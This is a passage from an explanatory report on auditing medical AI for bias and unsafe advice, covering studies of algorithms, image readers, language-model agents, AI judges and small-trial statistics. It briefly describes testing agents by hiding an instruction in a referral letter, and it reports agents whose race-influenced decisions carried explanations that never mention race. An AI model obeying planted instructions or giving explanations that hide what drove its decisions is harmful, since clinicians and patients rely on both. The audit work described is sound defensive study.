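All four measures work only if the auditor knows which patients are ill or in need. The best-known study of bias in medical software found an algorithm that was calibrated for what it predicted but predicted the wrong quantity.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programs. These programs give people with complex health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, the program automatically identified patients for enrollment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and doctors considered those who scored above the 55th.

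The researchers were independent of the manufacturer and had no contact with it until they finished their analysis. They could do the work because they had data from a large academic hospital that used the software. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015 and included the risk scores, the insurance claims from which the software calculated them, and health records showing what happened next. The researchers also knew what the developer had trained the software to predict.

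"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compared Black and white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anemia and kidney failure at a given score. They therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help.

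The software did not use race as an input. The disparity came from its label, the quantity it was trained to predict. That label was a patient's total medical costs in the following year, used as a stand-in for need. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so cost understated Black patients' need. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made care harder to reach, and that discrimination and low trust in the health system may also have reduced its use.

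An audit that checked the score against its own label, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

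People often quote 46.5% as the result of fixing the algorithm, but it describes an ideal selection that no model made. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the improvement was smaller:

| What the new model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
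| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

The table is still strong evidence against the cost label. Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the model lost only some of its ability to find expensive patients. But a health system that mainly wants to save money has some reason to prefer the cost label, so choosing a label also meant deciding what the program was for.

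Human review corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with an expected 18.3% if the program had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper did not name the product. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight of the largest US health insurers declined to comment on the results.

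An auditor repeating this kind of study must have a measure of patients' health needs that is independent of the label. The researchers used diagnoses and laboratory results. Those also depend on people getting to a doctor, so the true gap in health may have been larger than the one they measured.

### Missed disease in medical images

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues looked for unequal performance in models that read chest x-rays. They trained models on three public collections totaling 707,626 images, both separately and combined. They then measured how often the models gave the label "no finding" to patients who had a disease, which they called the underdiagnosis rate.

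In the collection with the most detailed patient records, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and those with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The model also wrongly reported disease less often in healthy members of these groups, so its errors leaned toward calling these patients healthy. If it had simply been less accurate for them, it would have wrongly reported disease more often too.

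The pattern differed in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, where men and people over 80 had the highest rates, although the over-80 figure was based on only 37 test images without disease. The study tested research models, so it shows what standard training methods can produce but doesn't establish that any product on the market has the same fault.

Later work found similar gaps with other methods. According to *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (2026), Glocker and colleagues tested models for detecting fluid around the lungs, using one threshold for all patients. They found that a combined score for sensitivity and false alarms was about 11% lower than average for Black patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a newer kind of model trained on images and text together. The model's underdiagnosis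 rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points.

Software that analyses skin images can perform worse on dark skin. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) cites a study by Benčević and colleagues of software that outlines skin lesions. The overlap with the correct outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin.

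### Models that can infer race

Withholding race from the model did not prevent bias in the care-management software, and it is even less likely to work for images. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes research by Banerjee and colleagues in which models predicted patients' self-reported race from several types of scan. The models also succeeded on data from outside sources and on images so degraded that experts could not tell they were medical images. Differences in age or tissue density did not explain the result.

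A model that can detect race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Yang and colleagues investigated this by measuring how well the internal features of models trained to find disease predicted age, sex and race. The more demographic information the features contained, the more the models' error rates tended to differ between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models recognizing x-rays with no disease, and 0.71 for race in models finding fluid around the lungs. This is consistent with the models using demographic traits as shortcuts, as the pneumothorax model used chest drains, but a correlation across models doesn't prove it.

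### Whether corrections survive a move

Developers can reduce these gaps by, for example, giving underrepresented groups more weight in training or penalizing the model when its features reveal a patient's group. Such corrections worked well when Yang and colleagues tested them on data from the hospital that supplied the training data. In detecting an enlarged heart, the uncorrected model's miss rates for the oldest and youngest adults differed by 20 percentage points. Some corrected models closed this gap while keeping a similar overall AUC.

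The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared 16 combinations of disease and patient trait. In five, the models that were fairest at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. Overall accuracy was much more consistent across hospitals. A developer's AUC is therefore more likely to hold at a new hospital than its claim to have removed a bias.

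Models whose features held less demographic information were often the fairest at new sites. That suggests a way to choose between models before deployment, but *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can create new bias. Its x-ray experiment used data with the same distortion for training and testing, so it doesn't show what would happen at a new hospital. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) found no significant difference between six approaches in how widely AUC varied across groups, even without a change of hospital.

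Another option is to set a different threshold for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt this would work well. The number of thresholds multiplies when patients belong to several groups, small groups give unreliable estimates, and people may describe their race differently at different times. Making error rates equal can also require the hospital to worsen performance for one group without helping another, which is hard to defend in medicine.

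*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (2026) concludes that results on a developer's own test data don't show that a correction for bias will still work at other institutions. An auditor should repeat the comparison of the system's performance between patient groups on local patients, even if the developer has already published one.

### Swap tests for language models

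Language models allow a more direct test. An auditor writes up a case, makes copies that differ only in a word such as "Black" or "white", and compares the answers. Because the patient is otherwise identical, disease rates that vary between groups can't explain a difference in the answers. The auditor needs only the access an ordinary user has.

Social scientists used this design long before language models existed. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers matched résumés with names common among white or Black Americans.

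In 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The models more often directed patients labeled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ toward urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. Neither guidelines nor clinical reasoning supported these differences, and all nine models showed the same patterns.

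Biases differ between models and tasks, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a product has the biases researchers found in another one. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese language models. One of them, Qwen, recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and suggested that women needed less pain medication.

A swap test can also miss bias. In a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus warn that experiments can underestimate discrimination because few aspects of a person's identity are as easy to change as a name. Patients can also reveal who they are by how they write, and *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) cites early evidence that language models can infer many of their users' traits this way. Changing one word does not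 test for this inference.

### *Disparity Laundering*

Developers increasingly combine several language models, or copies of one, into a team that discusses a case before deciding, hoping that the models will correct one another's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also removes bias.

The researchers took 120 real emergency encounters and wrote each one in five versions, four describing the patient as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian and one giving no race. They tested teams made up of five copies of the same model. The copies first answered alone, then read some of the other copies' answers and revised their own over two rounds. A final step combined the five answers into one decision. The researchers used five models and four patterns of communication, which made 20 kinds of team, and ran each kind three times.

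The main outcome was urgency on a standard triage scale from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams on average rated the Black version more urgent than the white version. In the other three, there was no difference.

| Model | Answers from single models that changed with race: Black version more urgent / white version more urgent | Average gap in team decisions (triage levels) |
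|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 80 / 25 | 0.031–0.064 |
| Mistral | 127 / 26 | 0.019–0.069 |
| MedGemma | 93 / 24 | 0.039–0.058 |
| Phi-4 | 63 / 26 | 0.025–0.042 |
| Llama | 99 / 11 | 0.039–0.061 |

The second column shows why auditors need to look at the direction of changes as well as their number. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some decisions would change even if race had no effect. Random changes should go equally often in both directions, but these went one way more often than the other.

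The gaps were small. For example, when all the Qwen3 agents could read one another's answers, the team's decision differed between the Black and white versions in 29 of 360 pairs. The decision was more urgent for the Black version in 23 of these and for the white version in six. The average gap of 0.047 levels is far smaller than the teams' ordinary errors, which averaged about 0.7 to 1 level.

The 60 runs were not independent, since they all used the same 120 cases from one emergency department and each kind of team was run three times. Wang and colleagues present their figures as descriptive and base their conclusions on the consistent direction of the effect. That consistency is reasonable evidence that these models respond to race, but the size of the effect could be quite different at another hospital.

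Discussion did not reliably reduce the gap, which grew in 12 of the 20 kinds of team, shrank in seven and stayed the same in one. Removing race from the information in the final step barely helped, because race had already influenced the agents' triage levels and test orders. Telling every agent to set stereotypes aside made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 kinds of team.

These differences would be hard to find by checking one patient's record at a time, because the teams were about equally accurate on the Black and white versions and each decision looked plausible by itself. When the agents explained their answers in an additional experiment, none of the 1,983 explanations for the differing decisions mentioned race. Someone reading them for signs of bias would have found nothing, and an AI judge might have found nothing either. Wang and colleagues conclude that auditors should run the whole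 team on each version and compare the final decisions, since a team can't be certified by testing its models individually.

As a remedy, they propose giving each of the five agents a different version of the patient. When every agent could read all the others, the gap between the agents that saw the Black and white versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the original gap in team decisions. The two gaps are measured slightly differently, because a mixed team makes only one decision. Hiding the patient's race from every agent was simpler and also worked in the experiment, making the gap zero by design and barely changing accuracy. But real records contain other clues to race, so this might work less well in a hospital.

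### When a difference is justified

Wang and colleagues argue that a shift toward more urgent care for Black patients can cause harm, even if it seems like a welcome correction for past neglect. Emergency departments have limited staff and beds, so moving one patient forward moves others back. Unnecessary tests and admissions can also do harm.

Their argument is strongest if the written case fully describes how ill the patient is. If staff record Black patients' symptoms less fully, a small shift toward urgency could bring decisions closer to what those patients need. The experiment can't rule this out because it did not follow patients' outcomes. But the teams also tended to treat the Hispanic and Asian versions as more urgent than the white one, which looks more like a general response to a mention of minority race than a correction for a known problem. The result shows that race affected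 the decision, but not which of the two decisions was right.

Medical software should sometimes treat groups of patients differently. A doctor who sees a young woman with abdominal pain should consider pregnancy, and software that ignored sex would be dangerous. Wang and colleagues allowed for this in a separate test of sex bias by choosing 118 cases in which the patient's sex should make no difference. Other auditors could allow for it by asking clinicians to agree, before the test, on which traits may affect each decision and why.

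A difference is easiest to defend when good evidence links the trait to the disease and clinicians lack a more direct measurement. Even established justifications can be wrong. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) recounts how laboratories adjusted estimates of kidney function upward for Black patients, on the theory that they had more muscle. The adjustment made their kidneys look healthier than they were and could delay referral to a specialist. In 2021, a task force of US kidney organizations recommended an equation without race.

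### What these tests cannot see

An auditor can compare patient groups only if someone has recorded which group each patient belongs to. Yang and colleagues used six chest x-ray collections, and two of them included race. Obermeyer and colleagues had race from hospital records, but their categories did not let them study people with more than one racial identity. Swap tests avoid this problem because the auditor writes the group label, but they show only how a model responds to the label, not how well it serves people in that group.

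Patients who never reach the hospital are also missing from the audit data. Everyone in the care-management study had insurance, so it could not show how the software would have ranked uninsured people. An x-ray model may have equal sensitivity in two groups even though one group has far more trouble getting an x-ray. The audit would find no bias, but many ill people in that group would still go undiagnosed.

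Errors in the reference diagnosis are harder to notice, because they can make a biased model look fair. The labels in the x-ray collections came from software that read radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether that software worked equally well for all groups. The reports may also contain the radiologists' biases. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men have a disease, and that radiologists recorded it in 80 of the women and all of the men. The model finds 72 of the 80 recorded cases in women, none of the other 20, and 90 of the cases in men. The audit would report a sensitivity of 90% for both sexes, but the true figure for women is 72%.

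## Testing language models and AI agents for unsafe medical advice

Language models are harder to audit than image readers because there is rarely a single right answer to compare their output with. Two doctors can give the same patient different advice and both be right. A reply can also be dangerous even if every sentence in it is accurate. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has had a burning feeling in his chest since dinner and his jaw aches. The chatbot correctly replies that acid reflux often causes a burning feeling in the chest, and suggests an antacid. But he may be having a heart attack, and the reply doesn't tell him to call an ambulance.

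Omissions like this may be the most important errors to look for. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* cites a study by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which omissions accounted for most of the potential for severe harm in advice on single consultations. It also cites evidence that medically irrelevant changes to a patient's message can alter the treatment a model recommends, so a result for one wording may not hold for another.

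Agents add another difficulty because they make a series of decisions. An agent can recommend on the first day that a patient go home, then reach the right diagnosis on the third.

### Written cases and rubrics

The simplest test uses written cases. Clinicians describe a patient in a paragraph or two, the auditor gives the description to the model, and graders score the answer. Because many answers can be acceptable, the clinicians also write a rubric for each case, listing what a good answer should contain and avoid, with points for each item. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI, scores replies in health conversations against physician-written rubrics.

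A rubric makes grades easier to compare and to dispute, since anyone can see where an answer lost points. But a total score can hide a fatal omission. If the rubric for the man with chest pain had 20 items worth one point each, a reply that left out only the advice to call an ambulance would score 95%. Auditors can avoid this by marking some items as critical and reporting failures on them separately. Errors that nobody thought of when writing the rubric are harder to guard against, because a reply loses no points for them.

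Written cases also make diagnosis easier, because someone has already asked the right questions and picked out only the relevant findings. This may inflate language models' scores in particular. Rao and colleagues (2026), cited in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, found that models were accurate on final diagnoses but failed in more than 80% of attempts at a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms.

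### Simulated patients

An auditor can test whether a model can gather information by withholding most of the case. A second program, usually another language model, has the full record and plays the patient or supplies test results. The model being tested sees only the opening complaint and has to ask for everything else. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* reviews several benchmarks in which accuracy drops sharply when researchers turn written cases into conversations like this.

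An auditor can run thousands of conversations with simulated patients without putting anyone at risk. But a simulated patient can be much easier to talk to than a real one. A program that has the patient's record can give the exact time the pain began. A real patient may have forgotten, may not think an aching jaw is worth mentioning, or may be too frightened to read a long reply.

The auditor also has to decide what happens when the model orders a test that the patient's real doctors never ran. If the program makes up a plausible result, the case becomes partly fictional. If the program returns nothing, the model may lose marks for a sensible request.

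### Microsoft's MAI-DxO study

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system, MAI-DxO, did far better than doctors on simulated cases. The system coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of physicians, questioning the patient, ordering tests and revising their diagnosis as results arrive.

The benchmark consisted of 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published and a group of more ordinary cases from emergency departments. An earlier paper on the benchmark, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains that a language model called the Gatekeeper held the record of each journal case and released findings when the AI system or a doctor asked for them.

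MAI-DxO identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of the journal cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

This is strong evidence that an AI system can reach a diagnosis by choosing questions and tests, at least when the answers it gets are clear. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, contrasted the design with multiple-choice exams, which AI systems now pass easily. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," he said in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The emergency result is probably a better guide to everyday care than the journal result, because every journal case was chosen for being unusual.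 A test made up only of unusual cases can't measure how often a system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a common one.

The size of the lead depends on which doctors take part and which resources they may use. MAI-DxO was 3.8 times as accurate as physicians without references, but 2.3 times as accurate as those who could look things up. King and Nori (2025) put the ratio at more than four in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, when Microsoft announced the first version. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams, so the study doesn't show that MAI-DxO would outperform the care these patients receive.

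An auditor would also want to know which language model the system runs on, because a hospital that used a different model from the one tested could not rely on the 83% figure. In the 2025 paper, coordinating the agents raised the accuracy of various companies' models by 11 percentage points on average. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), much of the later improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

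The researchers scored the cost of the tests as well as the diagnosis. A version tuned to save money diagnosed 81% of the journal cases correctly, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems. But cost is a poor guide to safety, since leaving out an urgent test makes an investigation cheaper. The study also didn't measure the quality of treatment or what would have happened to patients.

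Microsoft next plans a prospective study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. KSL reports that the collaboration will test how well the system triages people in emergency waiting rooms. Microsoft has not given a start date. The study would replace the Gatekeeper with real patients, who may give vague or contradictory answers. Researchers would still need a trial to find out whether patients do better when doctors use the system.

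### Real users with scripted problems

A chatbot for the public has to work for people who don't know which of their symptoms matter. An auditor can test this by recruiting volunteers and giving each one a medical problem, described in everyday language, to act out. The volunteers consult the chatbot in their own words and then say what they would do next, such as call an ambulance or wait a few days. The auditor compares their choices with what a panel of doctors considers right, and with the choices of a control group whose members used a search engine or whatever they would normally use at home.

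When volunteers consult a chatbot about a scripted illness, the auditor grades the volunteer's decision, which can be wrong even when the chatbot's text is good. A volunteer may leave out the symptom that would have changed the advice, or read a list of five possible causes and pick the mildest. Tests with written cases can't detect either problem. But the volunteers aren't ill or afraid, and the script has already told them their symptoms, so the test may still make the chatbot look safer than it is.

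The key figure for these products is the share of emergencies they miss, which overall accuracy can hide. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test conversations describe an emergency, and a chatbot recommends the right level of urgency in 960 of the 1,000. Its accuracy is 96%, but all 40 errors could be in emergencies, which would mean it missed 80% of them. The auditor should also report false alarms, since a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency.

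Testing the product people use also matters, because a company may add its own instructions, safety filters and stored information about the user to a language model, and any of these can change the advice. Results for the model alone may not apply to the product, and they may stop applying if the company updates the model without announcing it.

### Repeated runs

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one good answer proves little. If a model gives unsafe advice with probability *p* each time, and the runs are independent, then:

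P(no unsafe answer in *n* runs) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 5%, an auditor who asks once will miss the problem 95% of the time. Even 20 runs will all look safe 36% of the time. The auditor needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

By the same formula, if 100 runs of a case produce no unsafe answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean up to 30,000 unsafe answers if a million people asked the same question. Repeated runs also can't detect an error that the model makes every time, such as telling the man with chest pain to take an antacid, because its answers are consistent.

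### Misleading and hostile inputs

Auditors also check how a model responds when the input is wrong or someone tries to manipulate it. MedGuard, a benchmark published in *Communications Medicine*, tests this along with privacy and fairness. It has 1,000 expert-checked questions. Some contain misspellings or everyday terms in place of medical ones. Others test whether the model will reveal confidential information or agree with a user's false statement.

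The researchers tried MedGuard on 16 language models, including commercial, open and specialist medical ones. All 16 averaged lower scores on its questions than on ordinary tests of medical knowledge, according to UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026), from the University of Virginia, where one of the researchers works. Five medical professionals answered 200 of the questions and on average outscored the four models chosen for comparison, especially on fairness and resistance to manipulation. Instructing the models to behave safely helped only slightly and inconsistently.

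The researchers swapped sex, race or ethnicity and counted a model as equitable if its prediction stayed the same. Scores were lowest for race, where the average was 0.11 and no model scored above 0.5.

Of the 100 equity questions behind that score, 50 asked the models to predict healthcare costs and 50 asked about the risk of death. The care-management study showed that costs can differ by race among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model could predict costs accurately and still fail the test. A failure on a cost question is therefore weaker evidence of a mistaken medical judgment than a failure on a question about the risk of death.

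Agents need additional tests because they read documents and act on them. For example, an auditor might hide an instruction in a referral letter and see whether the agent follows it.

### Replaying real admissions

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* describes an audit designed to rate the decisions a system makes on the way to its diagnosis, which none of the methods above does. The audit used 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions at a teaching hospital in China, 96 from MIMIC-IV (a database of records from a US hospital), and 108 teaching cases from ASCENT (a public benchmark covering several specialties).

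The researchers replayed each case from admission onward. Software split the record into events and worked out when each result became available. At each checkpoint, usually a day with new results, the AI system saw only what doctors could have known by then, plus its own earlier decisions. It then had to list possible diagnoses, recommend tests and treatment, and advise whether the patient should stay in hospital. When a result's timing was unclear, the researchers released it on the latest plausible day. They hid the treating doctors' opinions and plans so that the system couldn't copy them.

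Releasing the evidence in order makes a large difference. For comparison, the researchers gave the systems all the results from the Chinese hospital's cases at once and asked what they would have decided at each earlier point. In 52.8% of these intermediate decisions, the systems cited results that did not exist yet. An audit that uses complete records therefore partly tests how well a system decides with information it would not yet have in practice.

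The researchers tested seven systems on the Chinese cases. Three were general language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemma 3), two were medical models (MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-o1), and two were teams of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma 3. Only the four systems they ran on their own computers were also tested on the other two sources. MIMIC-IV's terms of use prohibit sending its text to public AI services, which ruled out GPT-5.6 Sol.

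The researchers rated each decision for clinical validity, from 2 (acceptable) to 0 (unacceptable), and for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). They called a decision potentially unsafe if its harm rating was 2 or more, meaning that it could credibly cause significant harm if staff followed it. They kept the ratings separate because an unjustified test may be unacceptable but harmless, while a defensible treatment can carry real risk. They rated a decision with several parts by its worst part, and also counted urgent actions that the system left out.

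A language model served as the AI judge and rated every decision. Annotators with clinical backgrounds then rated a sample of 300 of the 1,289 complete runs. Three people scored each decision in the sample, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. The researchers used this sample to correct the AI judge's figures.

### Right diagnoses after unsafe decisions

The table shows how often runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included an earlier bad decision, with 95% confidence intervals.

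| Source | At least one potentially unsafe decision | At least one unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% (42.9–66.9) | 24.8% (16.3–36.5) |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% (59.5–87.5) | 51.0% (34.9–66.9) |
| ASCENT | 39.6% (25.8–55.3) | 24.3% (18.5–32.0) |

GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision. Ranking systems by diagnostic accuracy could mislead a buyer, because Gemma 3 got more diagnoses right than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yet its successful runs more often included a potentially unsafe decision.

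In the Chinese cases, the systems failed to recommend urgent actions in 42% of the failures that clinicians recorded, and settled on a diagnosis too early in 15%. The share of decisions that were potentially unsafe rose from 23% at admission to 29% at the last checkpoint before discharge, after which hospital staff would no longer be there to notice a mistake.

A run counts as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe decision, so longer stays give a system more chances to fail. Length doesn't explain everything, because 40.5% of the successful runs in the Chinese cases already had an unsafe decision within the first two checkpoints after admission. The gap between the two hospitals partly reflects which systems the researchers tested at each. For the three single models that ran on every source, the Chinese figure was 63.6%, closer to the 76.2% for MIMIC-IV. The researchers ran each system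 only once per case, so the audit provides little evidence of how much a system's decisions vary between runs.

"Potentially unsafe" is a judgment about what could have happened, since no patient received care based on these decisions. The raters knew each patient's final diagnosis, which can make an earlier decision look worse than it did at the time. The researchers told the AI judge not to penalize a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it, and showed the annotators no later results. These precautions probably reduce hindsight bias but can't remove it, because the raters still knew the final diagnosis.

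The biggest gap is that the researchers did not rate the treating doctors' decisions on the same scale, so nobody knows whether 55.2% is better or worse than ordinary care. They acknowledge that people could use high error rates to dismiss AI tools that would reduce harm. The audit is better evidence for the narrower conclusion that a test of final diagnoses will miss many decisions that clinicians consider dangerous.

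### Correcting an agent's mistakes

Hospitals often plan to manage such mistakes by having a doctor approve or reject the system's recommendations. The researchers tested how feedback affects the system's later decisions by stopping each run at its first serious error and restarting it from there with different kinds of feedback. Clinicians rated the results for 150 errors.

| Feedback | Original error resolved at next checkpoint | New, unrelated unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
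|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Not accepted; reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Explanation of the error, the right action and the reason | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting a recommendation without explanation worked no better than saying nothing, though in a hospital it would still stop staff from acting on the recommendation, which may be its main purpose. A full explanation fixed most errors and worked about equally well as a structured list or ordinary prose, but new problems followed full explanations more often. Only 39.6% of the runs that received the structured explanation had a fully safe recovery, in which the system fixed the error, made a defensible decision and caused no new danger within two checkpoints.

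The researchers suspect that the systems kept following a correction after new results had made it out of date. Some support for this is that claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after an explanation, compared with 13% after a rejection. However, the overall increase in new problems is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.9 to 19.1 percentage points.

A language model drafted the corrections, and clinicians considered only 72% of them valid. Clinicians confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 cases, although the pattern was similar in those 84. A doctor who knew the patient might write better corrections and revise them as results came in. An auditor could test this by having the hospital's own clinicians supply the feedback.

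### AI judges

Rating free text takes clinicians a lot of time. In this audit, people made 4,116 individual ratings to cover 300 runs. Because of this workload, researchers often use a language model as the judge. Before relying on one, an auditor has to check how closely its ratings match those of clinicians.

Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. The AI judge in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* had a kappa of 0.54 with the clinicians' verdicts on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable. Kappa was 0.28 on whether a decision was unacceptable and lowest, at 0.21, on whether it was potentially unsafe, which is the question that matters most in a safety audit.

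The main AI judge was also too strict, rating 50.0% of all decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. Another judge could give a very different result. In one sample of runs that ended in acceptable diagnoses, the main judge found a potentially unsafe decision in 98.0% of runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol found one in 74.5%. If an audit reports only an AI judge's rate, that rate may depend as much on the judge as on the system being tested.

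Clinicians don't provide a fixed standard either, because they can disagree about how serious an error is. In a pilot study, all ten annotators rated the same 50 errors. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.16 on whether an error could cause moderate or severe harm and 0.04, barely better than chance, on whether the decision was unacceptable. Some of this disagreement is about medicine, such as how long a treatment can safely wait. Averaging the ratings into a single number doesn't show which annotators were right.

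It is sensible to have an AI judge rate every decision and clinicians rate a random sample, as these researchers did. The sample has to include decisions that the judge passed as safe, because clinicians who check only the flagged ones will find its false alarms but none of the dangers it missed. The auditors should also publish the criteria and say who applied them, because a stricter panel would find more unsafe decisions in the same system.

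## Why small internal studies miss harms

Developers and hospitals usually test a medical AI system on their own patients, and these internal studies are often small. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for registered trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They linked only 34 devices to a trial, and 25 of those 34 trials enrolled 500 people or fewer. A study of that size can measure average accuracy fairly well but can easily miss a rare harm or a failure in one group of patients.

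### Rare harms

Suppose a hospital tries a system on 300 patients and sees no harm. As with repeated runs of a language model, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is each patient's probability of harm. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If no harms occur among n patients, the upper 95% confidence limit on the harm rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 patients, the limit is 1%. The true rate may be zero, but the result is also consistent with a rate as high as 1%. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 patients without any harms.

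Only patients who could have suffered the harm count toward *n*. A missed diagnosis can only happen to someone who has the disease, so if 30 of the 300 patients have it and the system finds all 30, it could still miss up to 9.5% of cases. The rule also holds only if staff notice every harm. If they would notice only half, the limit for 300 patients doubles to 2%.

### Thin subgroups

In a study of 500 patients, a group that makes up 12% of the population contributes about 60 people. If 10% of patients have the disease, about six of those 60 have it. If the system finds five of the six, its sensitivity in this group is 83%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97% (Wilson's method). The system could therefore be missing more than half of the group's cases or almost none.

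The number of cases also varies by chance. With the same percentages, the study has a 15% chance of including three or fewer diseased patients from the minority group. If it includes six and the true sensitivity is 80%, the system has a 26% chance of detecting all six, and the developer could then report 100% sensitivity for that group.

Even large studies can include few cases from some patient groups. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. Only 77 of those stays involved Black patients who developed sepsis. The model caught 60% of these cases (interval about 49% to 70%), compared with 63% of cases in white patients. The researchers describe performance as similar across racial groups, but the data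 are also compatible with a ten-point gap.

A model can miss a much larger share of cases in a small group of patients than in other groups. Among patients under 34, the model detected 19 of 54 cases (35%), compared with 67% in patients over 69. The AUC did not show this gap, since it was higher in the younger group (0.87) than in the older one (0.75).

### How many patients it takes to find a gap

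Suppose a system's sensitivity is really 90% in the majority and 80% in a minority. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting such a gap, which they call the study's power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap. The number of diseased minority patients they need is:

*n* = [1.96 √((1 + 1/*k*) *p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*k*)]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

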